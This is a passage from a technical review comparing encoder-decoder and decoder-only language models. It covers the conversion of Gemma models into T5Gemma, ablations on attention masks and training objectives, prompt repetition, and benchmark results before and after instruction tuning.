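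The encoder-decoder models did worse at every size and every amount of data. In the largest setting, their loss was higher by about 0.7 nats (the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms). Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so their perplexity was about twice as high.

Alexander and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of training signal. With the same compute, their larger encoder-decoder models did no better than the smaller ones, and the loss was still falling steeply when training ended. Both are signs that a model has had too little data to make use of its parameters, which is expected with span corruption. Their largest run used less than a thousandth of the text that Zhang and colleagues used, so the result may reflect slow early learning under span corruption more than the performance that models eventually reach with it.

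The same researchers also designed a two-stack architecture, the double decoder, that avoids the shortage. The first stack processes the whole text with causal attention, and the second predicts it in blocks. For example, if a seven-token text is split into blocks of two, three and two, the second stack predicts the fourth token using the third token directly, because it is in the same block, and the first stack's results for the first two. Every token counts towards the loss once. The double decoder's final loss was about 0.2 nats higher than the decoder-only model's, a gap that Alexander and colleagues attribute to separating the context from the response.

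If they are right, having two stacks explains only a small part of the encoder-decoder models' deficit. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of having two stacks, because the double decoder also lacks bidirectional attention and did not have to switch from filling gaps to continuing text before the test. Alexander and colleagues did no instruction tuning, so their results cannot show whether it would have reversed the ranking.

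In *Comparing the Pretrained Models of Source Code by Re-pretraining*, Niu, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained published models of program code under uniform conditions and tested them on ten tasks, including code translation, summarisation and generation. That is close to what a test of the textbook rule would need. But they compared encoder-decoder models only with one another, because these models had twice the parameters of the others, with one stack the size of the encoder-only models and another the size of the decoder-only model. Comparing them with the other models would have been roughly fair by the standard of equal compute, which Wang and colleagues adopted.

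Which family does better before tuning can also depend on the training task. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares architectures for masked diffusion, in which a model learns to restore masked tokens and generates text by filling in a block of them over several steps. These models need several times as much pretraining compute as ordinary language models to reach the same quality. Replacing a single stack with an encoder and a decoder reduced that multiple from 9.6 to 7.8 for blocks of 32 tokens, and from 5.9 to 4.6 for blocks of eight. The encoder-decoder models were consistently better at equal compute, even though each of their stacks had less capacity than the single stack. Nearly all large diffusion language models still use the decoder-only design, which they inherited from ordinary language models.

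## What changes when a decoder-only model is converted into an encoder-decoder?

Google researchers have converted already trained decoder-only models into encoder-decoder models and tested both versions on the same benchmarks. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (April 2025) describes the method and applies it to Gemma 2, a family of open decoder-only models. The converted models became known as T5Gemma. *T5Gemma 2* (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, December 2025) did the same with Gemma 3 and added image input. In both generations, the converted models did better on some tasks and worse on others, but the pattern did not match the textbook rule.

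### The conversion, step by step

Gemma 2 2B has about 2.0 billion parameters in its 26 layers and another 0.6 billion in its embeddings. The researchers converted it into an encoder-decoder called 2B-2B.

1. They copied all 26 layers into an encoder and removed the causal mask, so that attention over the input became bidirectional. This step needs no new weights.
2. They copied the same 26 layers into a decoder and kept the causal mask there.
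3. They gave each decoder layer a cross-attention step and filled it with a copy of that layer's self-attention weights. Self-attention is the ordinary attention step, in which the tokens within one stack draw on each other.
4. They continued pretraining the whole model on up to 2 trillion tokens.

Self-attention weights are a reasonable starting point for cross-attention, because both use queries and keys to find relevant tokens. The fit is imperfect because each layer of the original model computes its keys from the vectors that enter that layer, while every cross-attention step computes them from the output of the encoder's last layer. Continued pretraining has to correct for this mismatch and for the encoder's new mask.

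The cost in parameters follows from the model's dimensions. Its vectors have 2,304 numbers. In each attention step, the query and output matrices are 2,304 × 2,048, and the key and value matrices are 2,304 × 1,024. For 26 layers that comes to

26 × (2 × 2,304 × 2,048 + 2 × 2,304 × 1,024) ≈ 368 million

The layers of the 2B-2B model therefore hold 2.0 + 2.0 + 0.37, or about 4.4 billion parameters.

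The researchers continued pretraining with prefix language modelling on Gemma 2's own pretraining data, cutting each sequence into two halves of 4,096 tokens. They also kept the distillation that Google had used for the original models. In distillation, a smaller model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives every possible next token, instead of learning only which token came next. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports an experiment in which a 2B model averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks with distillation and 60.3 without it.

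The converted models matched their originals on average after only tens of billions of tokens of training. Further training raised the average a little, and it raised scores a lot on a few tasks, such as GSM8K and DROP.

The two stacks can also differ in size. The 9B-2B model, for example, combines an encoder from Gemma 2 9B with a decoder from Gemma 2 2B. Because these stacks have different widths, the researchers could not reuse self-attention weights for cross-attention. They initialized cross-attention randomly and trained it alone for 1,000 steps before training the rest of the model.

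### What the method holds constant

A converted model shares all of its early training with the original, unlike T5 and GPT-3, which were trained separately. That shared training covers 2 trillion tokens of text for the 2B model and 8 trillion for the 9B model. The two versions also have the same vocabulary and nearly the same layers, and each token passes through about the same number of parameters in both.

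Training matched models from scratch, as with RedLLM and DecLLM, controls the training history even more strictly than conversion does. But those models were trained on only 1.6 trillion tokens of public text, while conversion lets researchers compare models as good as the ones companies release.

The original and converted models share the same training up to the conversion. The converted model then trains on up to 2 trillion more tokens, enough to double the training of Gemma 2 2B and add a quarter to that of the 9B model. Gemma 3 1B was originally trained on 2 trillion tokens and the 4B model on 4 trillion (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025), so conversion with about 2 trillion tokens adds 100% and 50% to their training.

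### The second generation merges two attention steps

T5Gemma 2 merges the decoder's self-attention and cross-attention into one operation. Each decoder layer combines the encoder's final vectors and the decoder's own vectors in one list, computes keys and values for all of them with the same matrices, and turns the attention scores into a single set of attention weights. The mask lets each decoder token attend to the whole input and to the output up to its own position.

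Ding, Jin and Ji (2026), in *Bongard*, a report on a model built from T5Gemma 2, point out that this works as a gate between input and output. Attention takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum. If Z(input) is the sum over the input tokens and Z(output) the sum over the output so far, then

result = g × (average over the input) + (1 − g) × (average over the output)

g = Z(input) / (Z(input) + Z(output))

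If the sum is 3 for the input and 1 for the output, for example, three quarters of the result comes from the input. With separate cross-attention, the input weights and the output weights each add up to one, so giving more weight to the input doesn't leave less for the output. When Ding and colleagues added a learned adjustment to the gate in a 1B-1B model, the loss on held-out examples rose by more than a quarter in both runs.

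Merging cross-attention with self-attention removes the 368 million parameters that cross-attention had added to the 2B-2B model. When Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues tested this in versions trained on 400 billion tokens, the average score fell from 47.8 to 47.5. Sharing one embedding table between the encoder and decoder removed another 590 million parameters and lowered the score by 0.1 points. They also tried using cross-attention in only every sixth layer, but this lowered the score by 1.3 points, and they rejected it.

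With merged attention, the decoder has the same matrices as the original Gemma 3. In the 4B-4B model, each stack has 3.2 billion parameters, as many as the layers of Gemma 3 4B. The remaining differences in design are that the encoder is bidirectional, the input and output have separate weights, and the decoder relies on the encoder's last layer.

### Which scores rise and which fall

The table shows each converted model's score minus the original's, in points, before instruction tuning. The two Gemma 2 models continued training with prefix language modelling and distillation, and the two Gemma 3 models with UL2 and no distillation.

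| Test | What the model has to do | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | count or calculate from a passage | +8.1 | +4.2 | +8.8 | +6.4 |
| GSM8K | solve arithmetic word problems | +18.0 | +9.6 | +7.8 | +5.9 |
| Winogrande | choose which of two nouns fits a gap | +4.3 | +4.4 | +2.1 | +3.6 |
| BoolQ | answer yes or no about a passage | +0.1 | +8.1 | +2.4 | +0.2 |
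| TriviaQA | answer trivia questions from memory | −8.9 | −1.4 | −10.8 | −12.6 |
| Natural Questions | answer search queries from memory | −2.3 | −0.8 | −0.7 | −3.0 |
| ARC-easy | answer easy school science questions | −3.9 | −3.0 | −4.5 | −7.6 |
| ARC-challenge | answer harder ones | −3.5 | −4.1 | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | solve varied reasoning puzzles | +11.7 | +5.8 | +0.2 | −7.2 |
| MATH | solve competition problems | +7.0 | +4.4 | +3.0 | −3.4 |
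| HumanEval | write short programs | +7.9 | +1.2 | +9.1 | −5.5 |
| MBPP | write short programs | +7.0 | +3.6 | +15.8 | −1.0 |

After conversion, scores on DROP, GSM8K, Winogrande and BoolQ rise in all four pairs, though two of the BoolQ gains are negligible. Scores on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and ARC-easy fall in all four. Scores on the reasoning, mathematics and code tests at the bottom rise in the first generation and in the second-generation 1B model, but fall in the second-generation 4B model.

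These differences are meaningful only between scores from the same evaluation. On Winogrande, for example, *Gemma 2* reports 71.3 and 80.6 for the original models, higher than the 69.5 and 78.7 of their converted versions, but *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* lists the same originals at 65.2 and 74.3. When Google evaluated the originals again for the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, they scored 65.4 and 73.9, close to the lower figures. The scoring method had evidently changed, and this shifted the originals' scores by more than the reported gain from conversion.

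The losses in factual recall are more consistent across evaluations. In the first evaluation, the original 2B model scores 30.7 on Natural Questions and the converted model scores 28.4. The later evaluations use a stricter scale, on which the original scores 17.2 and the converted model 15.1, but the loss is again about 2 points. TriviaQA scores barely differ between evaluations. The two losses of less than a point on Natural Questions are too small to be strong evidence on their own.

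### Using the prompt and recalling facts

The consistent gains are on tests where the prompt contains most of what the model needs. A DROP question might ask how many more yards one player ran than another, with the figures scattered through a match report. A GSM8K problem states all its quantities. In Winogrande, the model has to work out from the rest of the sentence whether, say, a trophy or a suitcase was too big. The consistent losses are on tests with no passage, where the model has to recall a fact from its training. Conversion therefore seems to help a model use its prompt and hurt its memory for facts.

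The same pattern appeared among models trained from scratch, with encoder-decoder models ahead on ANLI and decoder-only models ahead on ARC. Scores on XQuAD, a test of questions about passages in many languages, also fit this pattern, rising from 43.8 to 63.1 at 1B and from 68.1 to 70.6 at 4B.

BIG-Bench Hard does not fit this pattern, because the 4B model lost 7.2 points on its puzzles even though they are self-contained. The model also lost 5.5 points on HumanEval, where the prompt fully describes the program to be written.

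The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, is another exception. After conversion it gained 8.5 points on DROP, as the interpretation predicts, but its recall didn't fall. TriviaQA went from 14.3 to 14.8, Natural Questions from 2.8 to 3.0 and ARC-easy from 56.1 to 57.9. The original's TriviaQA score was low but high enough for a loss to show, since a 27% drop like the 1B model's would have lowered it by about 4 points.

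The model with unequal stacks is some evidence against the idea that the encoder handles the prompt while the decoder stores the facts.

| Test | 2B-2B | 9B-2B | 9B-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 51.2 | 66.2 | 75.2 |
| Natural Questions | 28.4 | 37.1 | 43.1 |
| GSM8K | 41.7 | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 51.9 | 51.6 | 74.7 |
| MATH | 24.2 | 23.6 | 37.8 |

A larger encoder raised the TriviaQA score by 15 points, and a larger decoder added another 9. On BIG-Bench Hard, the larger encoder made no difference and the larger decoder added 23 points. One explanation is that trivia answers are only a few words long, so most of the computation happens while the encoder processes the question. On BIG-Bench Hard and MATH, the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and the decoder produces all of that reasoning. The exact figures are provisional because the 9B-2B model was still improving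 when training ended, but much of a converted model's factual knowledge evidently reaches the answer through the encoder.

If so, facts could be getting lost in the handover, since the decoder gets only the encoder's last layer. Nobody has tested this.

### Would more training have done the same?

The converted models had more training than the originals, and that, rather than the architecture, might explain their gains. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* tests this by training the unconverted Gemma 2 2B on another 6 trillion tokens, at least three times as many as the conversion used. Its average over the pretraining benchmarks rose from 47.9 to 48.6, while the converted model reached 49.7. The paper concludes that extra compute cannot fully explain the improvement.

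That is a fair conclusion about the average, but the control is weaker evidence about individual tasks because the researchers published only its average score. The suite has 22 benchmarks, so the 18-point gain on GSM8K contributed 0.8 points of the converted model's 1.8-point average gain. The control's 0.7-point average gain could likewise come entirely from a 15-point rise on GSM8K. GSM8K and DROP were also the tasks that kept improving with more tokens during conversion, so their gains, the largest in the table, are the most likely to come partly from extra training.

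Extra training might also explain the losses, if continued pretraining overwrites facts the original model had memorised. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that decoder-only models can lose facts through further training. A 1B model's TriviaQA score fell from 56.7 to 53.3 after instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. That loss is smaller than those from three of the four conversions, and it came from training on very different data. Conversion used the same kind of text as the original pretraining, which should refresh common facts. The TriviaQA score of the Gemma 2 2B model trained on 6 trillion extra tokens would show whether forgetting is enough to explain the loss.

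### Distillation, data and doubled parameters

Distillation can produce a very similar pattern without changing the architecture. He et al. took a 1B decoder-only model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 60 billion more, using either plain next-token prediction or distillation from a 7B teacher.

| Test | Plain training | Distillation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 40.4 | 57.8 | +17.4 |
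| DROP | 29.8 | 41.9 | +12.1 |
| TriviaQA | 56.7 | 53.9 | −2.8 |
| Natural Questions | 25.5 | 24.7 | −0.8 |

They attribute the pattern to the teacher's confidence. The teacher assigns high probability to the right next step in a calculation, and the student learns it quickly. On obscure facts, the teacher spreads its probability over many answers, so the student gets a weaker signal than it would from the text itself. Late in training, most of what the student has yet to learn is obscure facts.

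This could explain part of the first generation's results, since those conversions used distillation, but the originals had used it too. The second generation is harder to explain this way. Google had distilled the original Gemma 3 models, but Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues left distillation out of the conversion because loading the teacher's probabilities added a lot of overhead. The findings of He and colleagues imply that a late switch to plain training should have helped factual recall, but the 1B and 4B models had the largest TriviaQA losses of all. The lack of distillation may have contributed to the 4B model's losses in reasoning and code, although dropping it changed the average score by less than half a point in trials at 270M and 1B.

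The training data also changed. The Gemma 2 conversion data came from a pool of 8 trillion tokens, while the original 2B model had trained on only 2 trillion, so the converted version may have seen text that the original had not. The second-generation data included images, which were new to the 1B model, so some of the 2 trillion tokens went to learning a skill that these text tests don't measure.

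In the first generation, conversion also more than doubles the number of parameters. Even at equal compute, a model with separate weights for input and output has more room to specialise. Two results show that extra parameters are not enough. With the encoder's attention kept causal, the 2B-2B model scored below the original before tuning. So did a 2B-2B model trained from scratch, with 47.1 against 47.9. Extra parameters should also improve memory for facts, but the converted models got worse at it. The extra parameters may still be necessary for the gains. No one has yet tested this by comparing a converted model with a decoder-only model of the same total size.

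### Training from scratch, and what the original leaves behind

Comparison with encoder-decoder models trained from scratch also shows how much of a converted model's performance comes from its original training as a decoder-only model. The researchers trained models of five sizes from scratch on 8 trillion tokens with prefix language modelling. The table gives average scores before instruction tuning.

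| Size of each stack, without starting vectors | Original decoder-only model | Converted | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15M | 23.4 | 22.8 | 24.0 |
| 57M | 26.7 | 26.9 | 28.1 |
| 205M | 32.3 | 31.6 | 30.9 |
| 780M | 39.7 | 39.5 | 37.7 |
| 2B | 47.9 | 49.7 | 47.1 |

Training from scratch worked better for the two smallest models and conversion for the three larger ones. At 2B, the model trained from scratch scored 2.6 points below the converted one, although it had processed twice as many tokens as the original training and the conversion combined. So before tuning, an encoder-decoder of this size beat the decoder-only model only if it had first been trained as a decoder.

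Results from converted models may not apply to other encoder-decoders, because converted models combine the architecture with knowledge acquired through causal language modelling. That combination may be better than either part alone. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) reports a related result for encoder-only models, which process text but do not generate it. At equal compute, training first with causal language modelling and then on masked words worked better than training on masked words throughout.

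The starting model can also limit the converted one. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) retrained decoder-only models as encoder-only models with 50 billion additional tokens, but they still performed close to the original decoders and worse than models trained as encoders from the start. The Gemma conversions used up to 40 times as many tokens, so they may resemble their starting models less, though how much less is unknown.

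Researchers could better isolate the effect of architecture by converting one of two copies of Gemma, adding parameters to the other, training both further on the same text with the same objective, and publishing the scores for each task. For now, the converted model in each pair also has more parameters and has been trained further with a new objective, so differences in scores can't be attributed to architecture alone.

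### After instruction tuning

Before tuning, the first-generation models led their originals by 1.8 points at 2B and 1.4 points at 9B. After instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, the leads grew to 7.1 and 4.9 points. Both versions got the same tuning data and methods, apart from the learning rate.

| Test after tuning | Gemma 2 2B | 2B-2B | Gemma 2 9B | 9B-9B |
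|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 58.0 | 70.7 | 84.3 | 88.6 |
| MGSM, the same kind of problem in several languages | 26.3 | 46.8 | 74.9 | 80.7 |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 49.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 | 76.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 44.8 | 57.5 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| HumanEval | 43.3 | 47.6 | 65.9 | 72.0 |
| MBPP | 37.8 | 44.0 | 59.2 | 64.8 |
| WMT23, translation | 65.2 | 59.9 | 72.0 | 71.1 |
| Average of 11 tests | 39.0 | 46.1 | 59.6 | 64.5 |

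Even the 2B-2B model trained from scratch, which had trailed the original before tuning, scored 43.9 after instruction tuning alone. This agrees with the studies that trained both families from scratch, in which encoder-decoder models gained more from tuning. Scores before tuning predicted scores afterwards only weakly. Among versions of the same size, the rank correlation between the two averaged 0.42 and was not statistically significant.

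The MMLU scores also suggest that the converted models may have lost less knowledge than it seemed. The 2B-2B model scored 5.1 points below the original before tuning and 11.7 points above it afterwards. Tuning is short and teaches few new facts, so the model probably already had much of the relevant knowledge but could not yet use it in a test. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) draws this distinction systematically, counting a fact as encoded if a model can complete the source text in which it appears, and as known if the model can also answer differently worded questions about it. Nobody has applied such a test to the Gemma pairs, and the published scores after tuning include neither TriviaQA nor Natural Questions.

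The second generation's results after tuning need more caution. Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues report GSM8K scores of 72.1 for the converted 1B model and 35.9 for the original. But the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* gives the original 62.8, which would reduce the lead from 36 points to 9. At 4B, the converted model scores 88.6, which is above the 84.0 that Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues report for the original but just below the 89.2 in the Gemma report. The tuning also differed. Google had used distillation and reinforcement learning for the originals, while the converted models had only a short course of distillation. On HumanEval, the two reports give similar scores for the 4B original, 70.7 and 71.3, and the converted model scores higher, at 76.8.

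These results are nearly the opposite of the textbook rule. After tuning, the converted models wrote better programs than the originals in all four pairs, even though code is supposed to suit decoder-only models. The originals stayed ahead at both sizes on only one first-generation test, and that was translation, which is supposed to suit encoder-decoder models. They led by 5.3 points at 2B and 0.9 at 9B.

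The second generation fits the rule better. On WMT24++, a translation test covering many more languages, conversion added 4.2 points at 1B and 0.8 at 4B before tuning. After tuning, the converted 1B model was still 3.8 points ahead of its decoder-only counterpart, while the converted 4B model was half a point behind. Training data may explain the difference between generations, since Google trained Gemma 2 mainly on English and added more multilingual text, including translated pairs, for Gemma 3. In both generations, the larger converted model scored within a point of its decoder-only counterpart after tuning.

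## Do the differences come from the attention pattern or from the training objective?

Conversion changes a Gemma model's attention mask, number of parameters, cross-attention and training objective at once. Other experiments, which change these features more or less one at a time, show that bidirectional attention over the input accounts for much of the advantage that encoder-decoder models have after tuning, and that a decoder-only model can also use such attention. The training objective can matter even more, but whether an objective helps depends on the attention mask.

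### From a causal decoder to T5 in four steps

Raffel and colleagues tested several architectures, each with two training objectives, when they developed T5. Five of their models form a series from a causal decoder to the final T5 design, with roughly one change from each row to the next. They measured the scores after fine-tuning on each task.

| Architecture and objective | SQuAD, exact answers | English to German, BLEU | News summaries, ROUGE-2 |
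|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder, causal language modelling | 53.8 | 25.23 | 17.54 |
| Prefix decoder, prefix language modelling | 76.9 | 26.28 | 17.84 |
| Prefix decoder, span corruption | 78.9 | 26.43 | 18.61 |
| Encoder-decoder with shared parameters, span corruption | 80.6 | 26.72 | 18.78 |
| Encoder-decoder with separate parameters, span corruption | 80.9 | 26.98 | 19.24 |

Bidirectional attention accounts for 23 of the 27 points between the top and bottom rows on SQuAD, and 1.05 of the 1.75 points in translation. In summarisation it accounts for only 0.3 of the 1.7 points, and the change of objective accounts for the largest share.

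The size of each step might differ if the changes were made in another order. The first step also changes the loss, since prefix language modelling computes it on only the second part of each text. That should put the prefix decoder at a disadvantage, so the change in loss probably doesn't explain the gain.

### Bidirectional attention over the input

The causal and prefix decoders that Wang and colleagues trained with span corruption differ only in their attention mask, so comparing them is a cleaner test of its effect. After instruction tuning, the prefix decoder scored 3.9 points higher on the EleutherAI tasks and 4.9 points higher on T0's tests. Its lead had grown with pretraining, from 2.6 and 3.1 points after 42 billion tokens to 3.2 and 4.4 after 84 billion. Without tuning, the two 84-billion-token models scored 37.8 and 37.7 on the EleutherAI tasks, so the benefit appeared only after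 instruction tuning.

Zhang and colleagues pretrained their decoder-only models with causal attention and did not allow bidirectional attention over the input until instruction tuning. The table gives average zero-shot scores after tuning.

| Parameters | Encoder-decoder | Decoder-only, causal | Decoder-only, bidirectional over the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 31.2 | 30.0 | 33.7 |
| 1B | 48.6 | 43.7 | 50.1 |
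| 2B | 50.2 | 53.8 | 56.2 |
| 4B | 55.6 | 54.6 | 58.1 |
| 8B | 59.7 | 58.3 | 63.0 |

The new mask raised the decoder-only score at every size, by 4.1 points on average, and the new score was always higher than the encoder-decoder score. The few-shot score rose by 3.0 points on average, but the 4B model's fell by 1.3.

The new mask also explains most of the encoder-decoder models' zero-shot advantage at equal compute. They lead causal models of half their size by 6.5, 1.8 and 5.1 points, but these leads shrink to 0.1, −0.5 and 1.6 points when the smaller models use the new mask. A decoder-only model can adopt this mask without a second stack. Zhang and colleagues still consider the encoder-decoder models the better compromise between quality and compute. The few-shot scores support this view more strongly, since the encoder-decoder models lead by 3.2 and 5.4 points in two of the three comparisons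 and nearly tie in the other.

*Encoder-Decoder Gemma* reports the reverse experiment. The researchers converted Gemma 2 2B into an encoder-decoder model as before but left the encoder's attention causal.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma 2 2B | 47.9 | 39.0 |
| Converted, causal encoder | 45.6 | 41.7 |
| Converted, bidirectional encoder | 49.7 | 46.4 |

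In *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, using causal instead of bidirectional attention in the encoder lowered the converted model's score by 4.1 points before tuning and 4.7 after. The causal version scored below the original model before tuning but 2.7 points above it afterwards. About two thirds of the bidirectional version's lead over the original after tuning therefore depends on bidirectional attention. The rest must come from something else that conversion changed, such as the extra parameters, the extra training or the new objective. The tuning also differed slightly, because the original's score includes reinforcement learning and the other two do not. That stage changed the bidirectional version's average by only 0.3 points, so it is unlikely to explain the difference.

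### When a new mask makes no difference

Wang and colleagues also tried switching the attention mask at tuning, which barely changed the scores. They pretrained a causal decoder on 219 billion tokens with causal language modelling, then tuned one copy with causal attention and another with bidirectional attention over the input. The causal copy scored 51.3 on the EleutherAI tests and 52.1 on T0's tests, and the bidirectional copy scored 52.3 and 52.0.

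One likely reason is the length of tuning. Wang and colleagues tuned for 10,000 steps and Zhang and colleagues for 190,000, with the same learning rate. A model pretrained with causal attention has learned to compute each word's vector using only that word and the words before it. When the mask changes to include later words, every layer after the first receives vectors unlike those it learned to process, and the weights need time to adjust. *PreDiff-LM* (2026), which describes a method for turning ordinary language models into diffusion models, keeps attention over the prompt causal for this reason. It presents the reason as a hypothesis about reusing causally trained weights, and leaves open whether causal attention over the prompt would suit a model trained from scratch.

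Evidence from models trained with both kinds of attention supports this explanation. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) reports on models trained on various mixtures of causal language modelling and masked-word prediction with bidirectional attention. Applying a prefix mask at test time, with no further training, raised scores by more than one percentage point for most of the mixtures.

However, *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs* (2024) reports that causally trained models can learn to use bidirectional attention on the prompt with a few hours of light finetuning on limited hardware. If so, 10,000 steps should have been plenty, and another difference between the two studies may matter more than the number of steps.

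Position encoding is a possible explanation. Wang and colleagues' models learn an adjustment to the attention scores for each range of distances between tokens. A causal model never attends to later tokens, so it cannot learn suitable adjustments for them. The rotary embeddings in the later study apply a fixed formula in both directions, which may make the switch easier. Neither study tested this. Tuning the older causal decoder for 190,000 steps with each mask would show whether training time alone is enough.

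A prefix mask can also make a model's output worse, even when the model is trained with it. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a model that plans the synthesis of chemical compounds. Its predecessor was an encoder-decoder model, so the researchers tried to recover that model's bidirectional attention by training a version with a prefix mask. The causal version found the correct route more often with every type of prompt they tested, both as its first suggestion and among its first ten. The prompts were formal specifications of the task, so the results may not carry over to prompts written in prose.

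### Repeating the prompt

Writing the prompt twice gives a causal model some of the effect of bidirectional attention, because each token in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. In "That is good. That is good.", for example, the second "That" can attend to the first "good". *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) used this method to produce better sentence embeddings, taking them only from the second copy.

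Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested the effect of repeating the prompt on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which they asked to answer without reasoning first. Repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and significantly worsened them in none, though the threshold for statistical significance was a lenient 10%.

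The pattern of gains fits the mask explanation. Repetition helped more on multiple-choice questions when the answer options came before the question. In that order, a causal model can't use the question when it processes the options, unless the prompt is repeated. Repetition helped most on tasks that Leviathan and colleagues designed to test it. In one, the model gets a list of 50 names and has to give the 25th. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this task from 21% to 97%.

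As a control, the researchers padded the prompt with full stops to the length of a repeated prompt. This did not help, which rules out length as the cause. But full stops carry no content, so the control can't show whether repetition helps by providing wider context or by making the model process the same words twice. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) suggests that extra copies also let a model devote more processing to each token, but that models need finetuning to make full use of the copies.

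An experiment with images suggests the same conclusion. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) compares the effect of repeating an image in Qwen3-VL, which has causal attention over an image, and Gemma 3, which has bidirectional attention within each image. The order of the patches in the second copy hardly mattered in either model, and the paper attributes the gain from repetition to the second look at the whole image. Every patch in Gemma 3 can already attend to the others in the same image, so any gain in that model must have another cause, such as extra processing or seeing the image again with the question in context.

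Repeating a long prompt takes a lot of computation because attention compares every token with the ones before it, so doubling the length quadruples the comparisons. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) repeats only the tokens that are hardest for the model to predict, on the theory that the surrounding text contains the least information about them. This kept most of the gain from full repetition on eight benchmarks while using 59% of its key-value cache (the stored keys and values of earlier tokens). Most of the benefit of repetition therefore seems to come from repeating only part of the prompt.

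When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, repeating the prompt helped significantly in only five of 28 tests and hurt in one. They point out that a model's reasoning often begins by restating the question, which amounts to repeating the prompt. A causal mask may therefore hurt performance much less when a model reasons before it answers.

### What causal attention cannot compute

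Bidirectional attention might also make some tasks possible that a causal model cannot do at all. *ENTP* (Ewer, Chae et al., 2025) studies this with an encoder that predicts each new token by reprocessing the whole text so far with bidirectional attention. Generating n tokens this way takes time proportional to n³, compared with n² for a causal decoder that stores its earlier results.

Proofs show that an encoder can exactly compute some functions that a causal decoder of the same size cannot, and vice versa. These proofs assume unrealistic conditions, such as an unlimited vocabulary. If approximation is enough, an encoder can imitate any causal decoder, because slightly longer vectors let it reproduce the effect of the causal mask.

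The converse fails on a task called Count3. Given a sequence of n numbers, the model has to count the pairs whose sum with the last number is divisible by n, then output the remainder when that count is divided by n. In the sequence 0, 1, 3, 4, 4, n is 5 and the last number is 4. The pairs (0, 1), (1, 0) and (3, 3) give totals of 5, 5 and 10, so the answer is 3. When that 3 joins the sequence, the divisor becomes 6 and the earlier checks can't be reused. A causal decoder has to keep the vectors it computed for shorter sequences, while the encoder recomputes all of its vectors. Ewer and colleagues show that a causal decoder would need a number of layers proportional to n, provided that their conjecture about the fastest possible algorithms for Count3 is correct.

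The 2024 version of *ENTP* trained small models to extend sequences of 16 random numbers to 64. The encoder became nearly perfect, but the causal decoder failed. A prefix decoder with bidirectional attention over the first 16 numbers did slightly better than the causal decoder but also failed. Fine-tuned Llama 3 and GPT-4o struggled too.

This is an argument for recomputing everything at each step. Ordinary encoder-decoder models process the input once and write the output with causal attention, so they would probably fail at Count3, as the prefix decoder did. A causal decoder can also solve the task if it first writes out about as many intermediate steps as there are numbers in the sequence. The encoder's advantage was small on ordinary text, with a perplexity of 104.6 compared with the decoder's 110.5 after training on web pages.

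### Separate parameters for input and output

When the two stacks have separate parameters, the encoder can specialise in analysing the input and the decoder in writing. In the last row of the T5 series, separating the parameters doubled the size of the model but added only 0.3 points on SQuAD, 0.26 in translation and 0.46 in summarisation.

In Wang and colleagues' study, whether a second stack helped depended on the training objective. With span corruption, the encoder-decoder model scored 0.3 points higher than the prefix decoder on the EleutherAI tasks after tuning and 5.4 points higher on T0's tests. With prefix language modelling, it scored 4.7 and 8.2 points lower, even though it had more than twice as many parameters.

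*Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, the October 2026 study of masked diffusion models, has the largest compute-matched comparison of one-stack and two-stack designs. The table shows how much training compute each design needs to predict text as well as an ordinary language model, as a multiple of that model's compute.

| Tokens per block | One stack | Encoder and decoder | Compute saved |
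|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 27% |
| 8 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 22% |
| 16 | 7.8 | 6.3 | 19% |
| 32 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 19% |

The researchers trained about 1,700 models in all, each with the same random seed. They then tested the result with about three times as much compute as their largest earlier runs. The gap between the encoder-decoder diffusion models and the ordinary language model was almost exactly what they had predicted from the smaller runs. They conclude that each stack uses compute more efficiently when it has only one job.

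Another, simpler explanation is that the encoder-decoder version needs less compute per training step. To train on all blocks at once, a single-stack model has to pass two versions of the text through every layer, one complete and one with masked tokens. The encoder-decoder version passes the complete text only through the encoder's layers and the masked text only through the decoder's. With the same total number of layers, this roughly halves the compute per step, so the model can train on about twice as much text for the same compute. A comparison at equal compute can't distinguish this saving from a benefit of specialisation. Ordinary decoder-only models process each text only once in training, so using two stacks would not bring them the same saving.

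Most of the layers should go to the decoder in these models. The best share for the decoder was about

0.556 + 0.043 × log₂(block size)

which comes to 64% for blocks of four tokens and 77% for blocks of 32.

### Does attention to the input fade as the output grows?

In a decoder-only model, input and output tokens share the same attention weights. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2023) argue in *Decoder-Only or Encoder-Decoder?* that the model therefore attends less and less to the input as the output grows. If a model spread its attention evenly over all tokens, a 100-token input would get half the weight after 100 tokens of output and a quarter after 300. Separate cross-attention avoids this because its weights are divided only among the input tokens.

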